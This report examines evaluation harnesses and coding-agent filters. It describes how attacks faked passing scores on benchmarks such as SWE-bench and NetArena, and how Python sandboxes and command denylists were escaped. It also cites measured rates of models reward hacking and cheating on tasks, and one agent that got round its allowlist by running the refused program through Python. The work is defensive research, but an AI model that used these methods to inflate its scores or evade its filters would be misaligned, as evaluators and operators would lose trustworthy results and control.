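NetArena, a benchmark for managing computer networks, comes closest to a direct test of the filters discussed so far. In 5,000 of its 5,030 tasks, the model writes Python code that manipulates a map of a network. The harness ran that code with exec() inside the scorer's process. Its only filter removed lines that began with the word "import".

In BenchJack's attack, the model's code replaced the scorer's comparison function with one that always reported a pass, so all 5,000 tasks counted as correct. No import rule could have prevented this, because the attack needed no forbidden module. The scorer was already in memory, where the model's code could reach it.

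NetArena's other two sections let the model issue commands. One checked them against a short denylist, then ran them with shell=True. The model could bypass the denylist by having a second shell run the command. The other section ran commands as root after checking a similar list. Some containers were also privileged, and the harness gave them the host's network connection and the credentials for a cluster of machines. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker could have gone beyond faking scores and taken control of the host.

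### The misplaced boundary in SWE-bench

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that its designers rely on from input that someone else controls. In SWE-bench Verified, that input is the agent's patch, a set of changes to a software project. The harness applies the patch in a container, restores the official test files in case the agent altered them, runs the tests and reads the results from a log.

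The harness doesn't remove other files that the patch adds. Pytest, which runs many of the tests, automatically loads certain configuration files from the project, and such a file can change how pytest reports a result. Wang and colleagues submitted a nine-line file of this kind for every task, and the harness marked all 500 tasks as solved.

The designers protected the tests by restoring the test files, but the untrusted code runs in the same process that reports whether the tests passed. The security boundary should therefore lie between that process and the program that decides the score. At that point, the harness only searches for lines marking a test as passed. Moving the patch to a fresh container doesn't help, because the patch includes the extra file.

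This flaw is separate from the quality of the tests. R&D World reported that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified earlier in 2026 after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. A flawed test can produce the wrong result for an honest solution even without any tampering.

### What happened after repairs

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, and then ran BenchJack again. The table shows how many tasks their attacks passed without solving them. (They list 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench in one place but count 241 in the results.)

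| Benchmark | Work it tests | Main flaw | Before repair | After one round of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Trusted output | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software repairs | Shared environment, trusted output | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| FrontierSWE | Very long programming projects | Shared environment, trusted output | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
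| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | Available answers, scoring gaps | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Use of coding skills | Shared environment | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Shared environment | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | Trusted output | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| WebArena | Use of websites | Available answers, loose text matching | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |
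| NetArena | Network management | Code execution | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | Code execution | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 |

The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but new attacks succeeded on most tasks in six of the ten benchmarks. A developer who tested only the original attacks would have wrongly concluded that the repairs had worked. MITRE's warning that denylists may stop a known attack but miss a small variation also applies to these repairs.

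The repair to SWE-bench Verified rejected any patch that touched a list of risky configuration files and required more realistic test names in the log. The next attack used an ordinary Python module, which ran as soon as the tests loaded the project, and still passed 80% of the tasks. A list of forbidden file names can't cover every place hostile code might go, because the agent has to change the project's Python files and the tests have to load them.

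NetArena's repair was more elaborate. It removed dangerous built-in functions, extended the line filter to other ways of importing, and restored the scorer's own functions if the model's code had changed them. It left a graph library available because honest answers needed it, and the reported attack on the repaired version changed a function in that library, which the scorer also used. The repair also replaced the command denylists with allowlists. The attack didn't involve the allowlists, but the sections that use them have only about 30 tasks, so this is weak evidence that they work.

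A fix to Terminal-Bench's scoring failed because the agent had root access in the container where the tests ran. The fix put a random secret marker on each side of the test output, so that the scorer would ignore anything printed elsewhere. But the agent could replace the shell program that ran the tests, and the replacement printed false results between the genuine markers.

SWE-bench Pro did better. Its repair moved the program that interprets the log out of the container, made the working files read-only, closed the network and rejected any run in which a required test had failed. The attack still passed 23% of tasks overall. All 171 successes were among the 266 Python tasks, a rate of 64%, and none of the reported attacks worked on the 465 tasks in other languages. The log now went to a safer place, but the agent's code could still influence what pytest wrote in it.

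Some narrow repairs worked. In AgentBench, the developers' agent replaced eval() with a parser that reads plain values such as numbers and lists and can't run code. This completely blocked attacks through eval(). The remaining attacks used the attacking agent's control over the environment where other checks ran.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the agent could produce the data that the scorer reads. Repairs tended to hold where that data came from a different user account, process or container. Their ten cases fit this explanation well, but they didn't test the effect of this separation on its own. A stronger repair agent might also have repaired more of the benchmarks.

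After three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks that had improved most (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), BenchJack's attacks worked on fewer than 10% of tasks in each, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack's failure to find further attacks on those two does not prove that none exist.

Wang and colleagues also offer developers a 30-question checklist, in which they say never to call eval() or exec() on text from an agent. Where this is unavoidable, they recommend "sandboxed interpreters with restricted builtins" and no access to files. NetArena's repair shows that restricting the built-in functions isn't enough if the interpreter still shares its libraries with the scorer.

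### How often models use these flaws

An audit can show that a false score is possible, but not how often a model under test will produce one unprompted. BenchJack's agent had the source code and explicit instructions to attack, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation is given a task and may know nothing about the scorer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using these attacks in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct.

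An audit can find that a flaw is open on every task without showing how often a model uses it, which determines how much the flaw can affect the model's score. If the model uses the flaw in 0.7% of runs, its score can rise by at most 0.7 percentage points, but if it uses the flaw in 30% of runs, the score may be nearly worthless.

Both figures are close to what METR observed in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which covers OpenAI's o3, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, but thought it might have missed some cases. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which tests AI research work, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually occurred in every run.

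METR suggested that reward hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and perhaps prompted the model to consider doing so. It also noted that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that the software around the model differed, so the comparison with its other tasks doesn't isolate the cause. Wang and colleagues cite METR for reward hacking in "more than 30% of evaluation runs", but METR's figures support that rate for RE-Bench, not for its evaluations as a whole.

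*Background* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an earlier METR report of models "modifying the tests or scoring code" and finding the answers used to check their work. It adds that an agent that can run code has many more ways to reach an unintended solution. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. This definition suits measurement because the score is wrong in either case.

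Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search records of past evaluations and found mostly low rates of cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by disabling the checks inside tests in at least 0.2% of runs, and by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1%. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, they succeeded by finding answers online in at least 0.3%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal benchmark in which models must exploit a particular security flaw. Models instead crashed the target server by flooding it, and the scorer counted the crash as a success.

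These are lower bounds because they count only successful cheating that the tool detected. Several models reviewed each record and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and NIST reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. On Cybench, the number of cases NIST found varied by model, with three from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from nine others.

More recent tests found higher rates of attempted cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear relationship between capability and cheating, but NIST describes an experiment with deliberately impossible coding tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. The experiments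 differ too much to settle whether cheating will increase as models improve. AISI's figures include any forbidden shortcut, so they don't show how often models exploited the flaws that BenchJack found.

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the project's history and copying the official repair. Without those answers, the score would be about 61%. The true score could be higher, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

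Even rare tampering can be dangerous when a flaw exposes the host. If a model tampers with one run in a thousand, its average score hardly changes, but an evaluation of 32,800 programs would contain about 33 such runs. If the container has access to Docker's control socket, one of those runs could be enough to take over the machine.

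## Filters that were broken in released software

Released products often have a public record of attacks and fixes, because researchers tend to report the flaws they find and developers publish the fixes. Such records are rare for the filters in evaluation harnesses. Several released products run Python behind filters much like AST-Guard or HumanEval's guard.

LangChain's PALChain answers mathematical questions, Hugging Face's smolagents is a library for building agents, and n8n automates office work. None of these products is an evaluation harness, but like a harness, each receives Python code as a string, tries to block dangerous operations by name, and then runs the code with its own permissions. A way around one of these filters depends on how Python works rather than on what the product is for, so it may well work on a similar filter in a harness.

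### PALChain

In PALChain, a user asks a question in ordinary words and the model writes a Python function named "solution" to calculate the answer. PALChain adds a line that prints the result, then runs the program with a default time limit of ten seconds. HumanEval's harness does much the same but adds tests.

In July 2023 PALChain received its first entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an attacker could run any code because PALChain accepted Python functions that launch system commands or execute strings. The attacker didn't need to write the Python. The security company Palo Alto Networks explains that a user could type an instruction instead of a mathematical question, and the model would probably turn it into code for PALChain to run.

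LangChain's remedy was a filter that parses the model's program into a syntax tree. In an early version of the source code, the filter refuses any program that contains an import statement or calls a function named system, exec, execfile or eval.

The databases list different LangChain versions as the fix for the original flaw. INCIBE gives version 0.0.236, whereas GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) gives 0.0.247 and links to three code changes. Safety, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, notes that in 0.0.247 LangChain moved PALChain from its main package to a separate one, langchain-experimental. This made the main package safer, but anyone who installed the experimental one still relied on the filter.

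On 1 September 2023, Palo Alto Networks told LangChain about a way around its filter. The filter blocked import statements and four listed names, but code could still load a module by calling a built-in function that wasn't on the list. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes the flaw as a bypass of an earlier fix. *CVE-2023-44467*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, reports that LangChain repaired the flaw by adding the missing name to the list.

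The next bypass used attributes. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight that the filter still allowed, any of which could help an attacker run arbitrary code. Most of them link ordinary objects to their classes or to the interpreter's internals, and the filter had checked only the names of functions a program called. A later version of LangChain's source forbids nine attributes and six function names.

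The fourth advisory led to a different kind of repair. NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the problem to an incomplete fix for the attribute flaw and says the package gave access to a Python interpreter "without an opt-in step". PALChain now starts only if the developer switches on an option called allow_dangerous_code. Developers are therefore told of the danger before they can enable PALChain, but the code is no safer to run.

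The table gives the dates, versions and severity scores. The scores come from INCIBE and range from 0 to 10, with 9 or more counting as critical. The version numbers for two of the experimental releases come from GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) and *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), and the details of the fourth advisory come from INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024).

| Advisory | Published | Severity | Affected versions | What LangChain added |
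|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-36258 | 3 July 2023 | 9.8 | langchain before 0.0.236 or 0.0.247, depending on the database | A ban on import statements and four function names |
| CVE-2023-44467 | 9 October 2023 | 9.8 | langchain-experimental up to 0.0.14 | The name of the function that imports modules |
| CVE-2024-27444 | 26 February 2024 | 9.8 | langchain-experimental before 0.0.52 | A list of forbidden attributes |
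| CVE-2024-38459 | 16 June 2024 | 7.8 | langchain-experimental before 0.0.61 | An option that the developer must switch on |

In a documentation change, *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, LangChain acknowledged that sandboxing Python is "well-known to be a very hard problem" and that the built-in checks are "no replacement for proper sandboxing". The sandbox has to be outside the Python process that runs LangChain's code, so LangChain made users responsible for it. Judging by the numbering of LangChain's changes, this warning came before the October 2023 repair.

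A maintainer has reasons to keep extending a filter even after admitting that it can't keep attackers out. The filter could still stop some accidents, and a maintainer can hardly leave a published flaw with a severity score of 9.8 unrepaired. But a user who sees each flaw marked as fixed may wrongly conclude that the current list is safe.

### Rexec, Bastion and pysandbox

By 2023, Python's developers had spent decades trying to make it safe to run untrusted code. Early versions of Python included two modules for this. Rexec gave a program restricted versions of operations such as importing modules and opening files, and Bastion wrapped an object so that untrusted code could use only some of its methods. They relied on a restricted mode in the interpreter that hid certain attributes and made others read-only.

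Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3, released in 2003. They explained in the release notes that a new kind of class had created new ways to break out of rexec, and that nobody had the time or interest to fix them. They later dropped both modules, along with restricted mode, from Python 3. In the notes to *pysandbox*, Stinner adds that restricted mode was unsafe because code could supply its own bytecode, the low-level instructions the interpreter executes.

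Rexec's history suggests that a list of forbidden features is also hard to maintain because Python keeps changing. A list that was complete for one version may have gaps in the next, so a harness developer who copies a list from 2021 and uses it with a current version has to check it against everything added since.

Pysandbox grew out of another failed sandbox, written by a developer called Tav, that hid sensitive attributes from untrusted code. In 2009 Tav challenged Python's core developers to break it, and they soon did. Stinner still thought the idea was promising and released pysandbox in June 2010. A chat bot on a French Python channel used it to run code, and most of the bot's users were trying to escape the sandbox. Stinner originally hoped to add pysandbox to Python itself once it was safe and stable.

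Pysandbox's last repairs resembled LangChain's. After the two escapes of 2013, Stinner blocked the function that compiles code and three more attributes. LangChain's list of four names, written ten years later, omitted that function, but its later list includes it. Pysandbox also blocked access to a function's global variables, a function's code and a type's subclasses, and LangChain eventually blocked the attributes for all three. Several of PALChain's gaps were therefore publicly documented long before anyone reported them in PALChain.

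Nick Coghlan, another Python core developer, concluded from pysandbox that only mechanisms provided by the platform, such as Linux containers, could be trusted, and those only to a degree. Even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, was hard to secure from inside a process. Platform mechanisms also take work to set up. In a 2014 discussion, Stinner mentioned hearing that PyPy's sandbox needed a policy that was very hard to write, but admitted to never having looked at it. Coghlan (2014) replied in *Reviving restricted mode?* that this sandbox and Fedora's both withhold system access by default, so the operator has to decide what to allow.

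### The 2016 challenge

On 8 April 2016, Jon Ribbens asked Python's developers to break the syntax-tree sandbox that Stinner later escaped through a library helper. He wanted to know whether inspecting the tree could fix the failures of earlier sandboxes, or whether even using Python as a calculator was "unfixably insecure".

Ribbens's sandbox had a stricter rule than PALChain's. It rejected any program that tried to use a name or attribute beginning with an underscore. Python programmers conventionally begin private names with an underscore, and Python's own special attributes begin with two, so the rule covered attributes that nobody had thought to list. It would have stopped the import function in PALChain's October 2023 advisory and all eight attributes in its February 2024 advisory. Ribbens also removed ten of Python's built-ins, including those that open files and compile code.

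In a benchmark, the rule would also reject some correct solutions, because Python files often end with a standard line that uses a name with leading underscores to check whether the file is running as the main program.

Participants found holes within days, and Ribbens patched them. On 12 April Chris Angelico called the exercise "a massive game of whack-a-mole". In a reply from the same exchange, which Angelico quoted, Ribbens said this would be true "if the names blacklist had to keep being extended", but that it hadn't been. Most of the sandbox used an allowlist, which contains only a limited number of things that can go wrong. Ribbens said 23 modules were permitted, and proposed to deal with problems by permitting fewer.

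Angelico had found that a permitted module for decimal arithmetic gave untrusted code access to settings that the trusted program also used. Ribbens doubted that anyone could use this to run code outside the sandbox. Angelico answered that nobody could prove there were no other shared objects, so the sandbox still depended on finding and blocking them one by one. For a clearer test, Angelico proposed fixing a minimum set of features in advance and declaring the experiment a failure if security required blocking any of them.

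Stinner thought counting modules was misleading, because the code behind a few visible names can be enormous. Almost any program needs Python's text-string type, which alone has about 20,000 lines of C code. Maciej Fijalkowski objected to the method itself, arguing that people could break and patch a sandbox many times without ever making it secure.

Ribbens rejected this account of the experiment. He said the question was whether a sandbox with few or no built-in functions could be secure, and that nobody had found another hole in the original set of features "after the first couple". Stinner replied that the exploits in the thread had already settled the question, and cited the escape through the library helper.

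Ribbens had a point about the list of names, because one general rule had replaced dozens of separate entries. But the sandbox had been public for only four days when Ribbens made that defence, too short a time to show that the list would stay the same. Removing a module after each hole is also patching, even if it shortens an allowlist instead of lengthening a denylist. The approach may work if it starts with very little, as newer interpreters such as Pydantic's Monty do.

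### Advisories from 2025

Smolagents' local executor goes through the syntax tree and carries out each operation itself, whereas PALChain checks the tree once and then hands the program to exec(). The executor can therefore check the objects a program uses as well as the names in its text.

Two advisories in 2025 showed that this wasn't enough. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), published in July, reported that code could escape the executor in version 1.14.0 through approved modules and functions, despite checks before and during execution. Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120* lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. In September, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) reported another escape, with a severity score of 7.6, in versions before 1.21.0. The executor hadn't fully checked special attributes, the kind of gap that LangChain had tried to close eighteen months earlier.

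Hugging Face fixed the executor in version 1.21.0, but JFrog advises against using it at all for agents that write code. JFrog suggests alternatives such as an executor that runs code in WebAssembly, a format designed to keep a program's memory separate from its host's.

The n8n case shows that WebAssembly doesn't isolate a program if the surrounding software gives it a way out. Companies use n8n to connect services such as customer databases and email, and users can add steps written in Python. n8n used to run these steps in Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, with a guard in the same process. The guard replaced the standard function for running a system command with one that raises an error, and blocked two ways to reach JavaScript.

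Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, describe two independent ways around the guard. One ran a system command through a standard Python module that can call functions in compiled libraries, so it never touched the function that n8n had replaced. The other used part of Pyodide to run code where the replacements didn't apply. In both cases, n8n had blocked one name for a capability but left the capability itself available, which is also the main weakness of HumanEval's guard.

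The escaped code ran with n8n's own permissions. If n8n was in a container, the container would normally keep the code away from the host, but the code could still reach n8n's database, which was attached to the container. An ordinary user could edit the database to become an administrator, and then see every password and key stored for the whole organisation.

The flaw, CVE-2025-68668, affects n8n versions from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail*, published on 26 December 2025. The open vulnerability database OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) gives it a score of 9.9. An attacker needs an account with permission to edit workflows, and the code in the reported attack comes from that user, not from a model. But Tokarev and Itach note that companies often use tools like n8n to carry out AI agents' decisions.

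The repair did more than add names to the guard. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* explains that n8n had introduced a task runner, a separate program for running Python, as an option in version 1.111.0 and made it the default in 2.0.0. Operators who couldn't upgrade could switch off Python or the whole code-running feature. Tokarev and Itach consider process isolation the right direction because it can prevent code from starting programs or reading secrets, whatever route the code takes. But a separate process does this only if the operator also restricts its permissions.

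### The filters without advisories

These cases prove that particular filters failed, and that two of PALChain's repairs blocked the reported route but left others open. They can't show how often filters fail, because a filter that nobody manages to break produces no advisory, and neither does a broken filter in a private harness that no outsider has examined. Without knowing how many filters are in use, we can't tell whether the three products with broken filters are a large or small share of the total.

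Popularity also affects the count. By May 2024 more than 81,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, LangChain, so researchers had good reason to look for flaws in it. A little-known harness with the same filter might go unexamined for years.

The absence of new advisories is just as hard to interpret. Safety's list of incomplete repairs to PALChain ends with the June 2024 advisory. The longer filter lists may have blocked further attacks, but researchers also have little reason to report new ways around them, because LangChain tells users that the checks "will not deter sophisticated attackers".

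Severity scores depend on assumptions about how people use the software, and they don't measure how often attacks happen. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) scores the July smolagents flaw 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) scores it 9.9. The lower score assumes that a person has to take some action for the attack to work and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, while the higher score assumes neither. The advisories for all three products describe what an attacker could do, but none reports an attack on a real user.

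A harness is in some ways less exposed than these products. PALChain might answer questions from anyone, while an evaluator normally chooses the tasks and can check them for planted instructions. But a model trying to raise its score doesn't need an outsider to prompt it, and its training data may well have included published advisories.

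## Controlled tests of command filters

Published advisories don't show how common weak filters are. In 2026, three groups tested the filters that coding agents apply to shell commands, and their results seem to conflict. Chen and Lin found gaps in most of the denylists they tested, and in Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, ten of eleven agents failed. But in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), switching on denylists in four agents cut the attack success rate from 41.7% to 1.3%.

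### How ShellSieve searches for gaps

ShellSieve is Chen and Lin's system for finding commands that a denylist misses. Coding agents such as Claude Code typically refuse commands on a denylist, run those on an allowlist, and send the rest to the user or a second model for a decision. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the requests they see, so asking them stops very little. Chen and Lin therefore concentrate on the denylist.

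Chen and Lin call an operation incompletely blocked if a list stops some of the commands that perform it but not others. It is fully blocked if, for every command *c* and arguments *a* that perform the operation, some rule *r* in the list gives *r*(*c*, *a*) = true. (The printed formula for full blocking contains a stray "not" that reverses it, but the explanation beside it is clear.) An operation counts as neither if the list blocks none of the commands that perform it, so when a list meant to protect passwords lets an agent read the project's instructions, that doesn't count as incomplete blocking.

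Chen and Lin limit the test to seven file operations: printing a file's contents, writing to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. They leave out network access, which would require simulated servers, and code execution, which has no single effect on files that a test could check.

ShellSieve puts every command through the same steps, whether it comes from a denylist or from the test machine's own programs:

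1. *Propose.* A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the command's documentation and a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard programs. It suggests which of the seven operations the command could perform without help from other commands, and with what arguments.
2. *Execute.* ShellSieve runs the suggestion in a sandbox on newly created files and checks the effect. To test printing, it puts a random token in a file and looks for the token in the output. To test deletion, it checks that the file has gone.
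3. *Repair.* If the check fails, the model gets the error message and can revise its suggestion, up to five times.
4. *Match.* ShellSieve compares what each command can do with what each denylist blocks. A command that performs a blocked operation without triggering a rule is a bypass.

For example, one list of six rules protects environment variable files. The model suggests that a file-copying program could both copy a file and print it if the destination is the output stream. In the sandbox, no new file appears, so the copying suggestion fails. The token does appear in the output, so ShellSieve records that the program can print files. None of the six rules mentions this program, so it is a bypass.

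Running every suggestion protects the results against a model that invents an option or misremembers a manual, because an invented option won't make the token appear. The model can still overlook commands that would have worked, so the number of bypasses is a lower bound.

### What ShellSieve found in 1,709 lists

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. Of the denylists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The tests ran in a Debian Linux container with its default tools.

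Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked it did so incompletely. Lists from the most popular projects did best on four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from projects with at least 1,000 stars, and the rate of incomplete blocking was above 44.4% in every popularity group.

Chen and Lin found a gap in a professionally maintained command list. Claude Code's automatic mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, and it sends these to a second model for review even if the user has allowed them. The list omitted a text-processing tool, standard on Unix-like systems, that can start a shell. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic.

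To be complete, a list meant to stop an agent from printing a file needed 217 more commands on average, and never fewer than 200. Lists against writing needed 97 and lists against deletion 54, but lists against changing permissions needed only three. Completing a list for every operation it blocked took 180 additions on average, and one list needed 603.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes trying to maintain a command denylist that would let a coding agent work on a physics program without reading the files at two protected locations. Over five weeks the denylist grew from 14 rules to 586, and the number of commands it named grew from 10 to 145. The last revision added 30 rules, without naming any new commands, because the list had blocked fifteen commands for a protected directory but not for a protected file.

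Roy's analysis found that the rules still covered only three of fifteen kinds of route to the protected files. The agent's sandbox covered nine, including two of those three, and neither covered the other five. One of these was the compiler, which has to read the files to build the program and can also print them. Roy worked most of this out from documentation and tried only two of the routes, so the analysis describes what the rules could cover but does not measure how often an agent would get past them.

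The 69.0% to 98.6% range probably overstates how often denylists fail to block what their authors wanted to block. Chen and Lin assumed, without interviewing the authors, that anyone who blocks a command means to block the file operations it performs. Suppose someone bans Python to stop an agent from running scripts. Because Python can read files, the list counts as an attempt to stop the agent from reading files, and it fails because many other programs can read them too. Chen and Lin defend the assumption by arguing that authors keep lists short to avoid blocking useful work. This argument is convincing for the six rules about environment variables, but less so for a ban on a general-purpose program.

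Chen and Lin's evidence about causes is also mixed. Less popular commands, as ranked by Debian's survey of installed software, were more likely to be bypasses, except for deletion, where popularity made almost no difference. This supports the idea that list authors don't know the rarer commands. Chen and Lin also found that commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform one. They conclude that list authors leave versatile commands off on purpose. But a command that performs three operations has three chances to get past a list, so the difference could arise even if nobody left these commands off deliberately.

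### GuardFall

Adversa AI is a security company, and it published GuardFall on 30 June 2026 on a website that invites readers to book a demo, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It did publish its test cases, which lets others check them. The testers took eleven popular open-source agents and found the code in each that decides whether a command may run. They then gave that code commands from five classes:

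- words with quotation marks inside them, which the shell removes
- variables that the shell replaces with spaces
- commands whose name is the output of another command
- encoded commands that one program decodes and passes to a shell
- less obvious programs or options that do the same damage as a forbidden command

ShellSieve looks for gaps of the last class. The other classes mostly rely on the difference between the text a filter reads and the command the shell finally runs.

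| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Search for forbidden patterns in the command's text | Hermes failed in all five classes, opencode in 16 of 16 cases, and Goose in 22 of 23 |
| Cline, Roo-Code | Splitting the command into words before matching (optional in Cline) | Cline failed in 2 of 13 cases and Roo-Code in 4 of 18 |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Approval by the user, with no text filter | No protection once the user switches approval off |
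| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A container | The container protected the host until the testers switched to a documented mode without it |
| Continue | Splitting the command, checking the shell's substitutions, and asking the user about doubtful cases | None of 21 cases could run without approval |

Ten agents failed, but the testers got past a text filter in only five of them. Three of the others had no filter, and two relied on a container that the user had to turn off first. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* blurs this distinction by describing tricks that bypass safeguards in "most open source AI coding agents".

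Hermes had about thirty forbidden patterns, but they did not stop commands that the shell would rewrite. Cline's results are more informative because the testers ran the same 13 cases with two settings. Cline let 8 through with only a denylist, and 2 when the testers added an allowlist. This is a small test of one agent, but it supports Saltzer and Schroeder's case for refusing by default.

Adversa AI calls Continue's filter the only sound, always-on defence in its survey, but much of that protection came from asking the user. In live tests with the normal settings, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 attacks. In automatic mode, which skips the questions, it refused six, and the other 18 ran or would have run. With the normal settings, Continue also asks about many harmless commands, which gives users a reason to turn on automatic mode.

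The success of the live attacks also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but issued the same command when a project's build file or documentation made it look like routine work. GuardFall shows that the filters have gaps and that attacks can exploit them, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### HarnessSecurity-Bench

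Zhu and colleagues use "harness" to mean the software around a coding agent's model, not an evaluation harness. They surveyed 40 coding agents for ten kinds of security mechanism and confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 combinations. In 109 of those 205, it was off until the user enabled it.

They then tested nine mechanisms in six agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. The 23 tasks were ordinary programming jobs, but the researchers had planted harmful instructions in the materials the agent would read. For example, a document might present deleting a database table as a necessary step before checking the work. Where an agent allowed it, they ran each task ten times with the mechanism on and ten times with it off, for 2,500 runs in total.

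After each run, separate automatic checks tested for the work the user had requested and for the harm the attacker wanted. "Utility" is the share of checks on the requested work that passed, and "attack success" is the share of checks for the harm that found it.

| Mechanism | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
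| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

Each of the four mechanisms had its own tasks and attacks, so the results don't show that denylists are safer than allowlists. The denylist seems to have done best, stopping nearly every attack and improving task performance.

The denylist figures also rest on very little evidence. They come from two tasks, and the attack in one never succeeded, with or without the list. The whole effect came from the other task, where the planted instructions told the agent to copy a signing key (a secret that proves who produced a piece of software). Across the four agents, the list reduced attack success on that task from 100 of 120 checks to 3 of 120. Those 120 checks come from only 40 runs, with three checks per run.

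Codex and gptme have built-in denylists that the researchers couldn't switch off. On the signing-key task, Codex let through 20% of the attack checks and gptme let through 80%. Three other agents also let through 80% with no denylist, so gptme's list may have had no effect. The most likely explanation is that a denylist stops very little beyond the attacks it happens to cover.

The denylist improved utility partly by preventing damage from the attack. With it off, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot put material from the stolen key into their required reports, which made the reports invalid. Preventing this accounted for 15 of the 29 extra checks that passed with the denylist on. An operator shouldn't expect a denylist to improve work that nobody is attacking.

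Allowlists reduced attack success from 100% to 23.3% in Claude Code, but only to 95% in gptme. In one run, Qwen Code's allowlist refused a forbidden checking program. The agent completed the legitimate checks and then ran the forbidden program through the Python interpreter, which the list permitted. The agent didn't need the program, since it completed the same task without it in another run.

Of the 162 checks that no longer passed under network isolation, 161 required the network. Passes on local code checks fell only from 437 to 436 out of 480. Read-only mode mainly broke tasks that required the agent to save its changes.

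### Whether a bypass exists and how often attacks succeed

ShellSieve and GuardFall look for any command that gets past a filter. HarnessSecurity-Bench measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. A filter can therefore do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

Suppose 200 commands can print a secrets file, and a denylist blocks six of them. Because these six are the familiar ones, a model uses one of them in 98% of its accidental attempts to print the file. The list then stops 98% of those attempts, even though 194 commands remain available. ShellSieve would count the list as incomplete, while a test of typical mistakes would give a failure rate of 2%.

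For a careless model, the rate is what matters. It doesn't want the file, so after a refusal it will probably do something else. Even so, a low rate adds up over a large evaluation. If the model makes 50 independent mistakes of this kind, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A persistent model responds to a refusal by trying another command. If it never repeats a refused command, it will meet at most six refusals before it finds one that works, so the list does not stop it, despite the 98% figure. Safety depends on whether a bypass exists and how hard it is to find.

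Finding a bypass seems to take little time or money. ShellSieve searched with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and the full evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use. An agent in a harness often gets the same kind of feedback as ShellSieve's model, since it can see error messages and the output of its commands.

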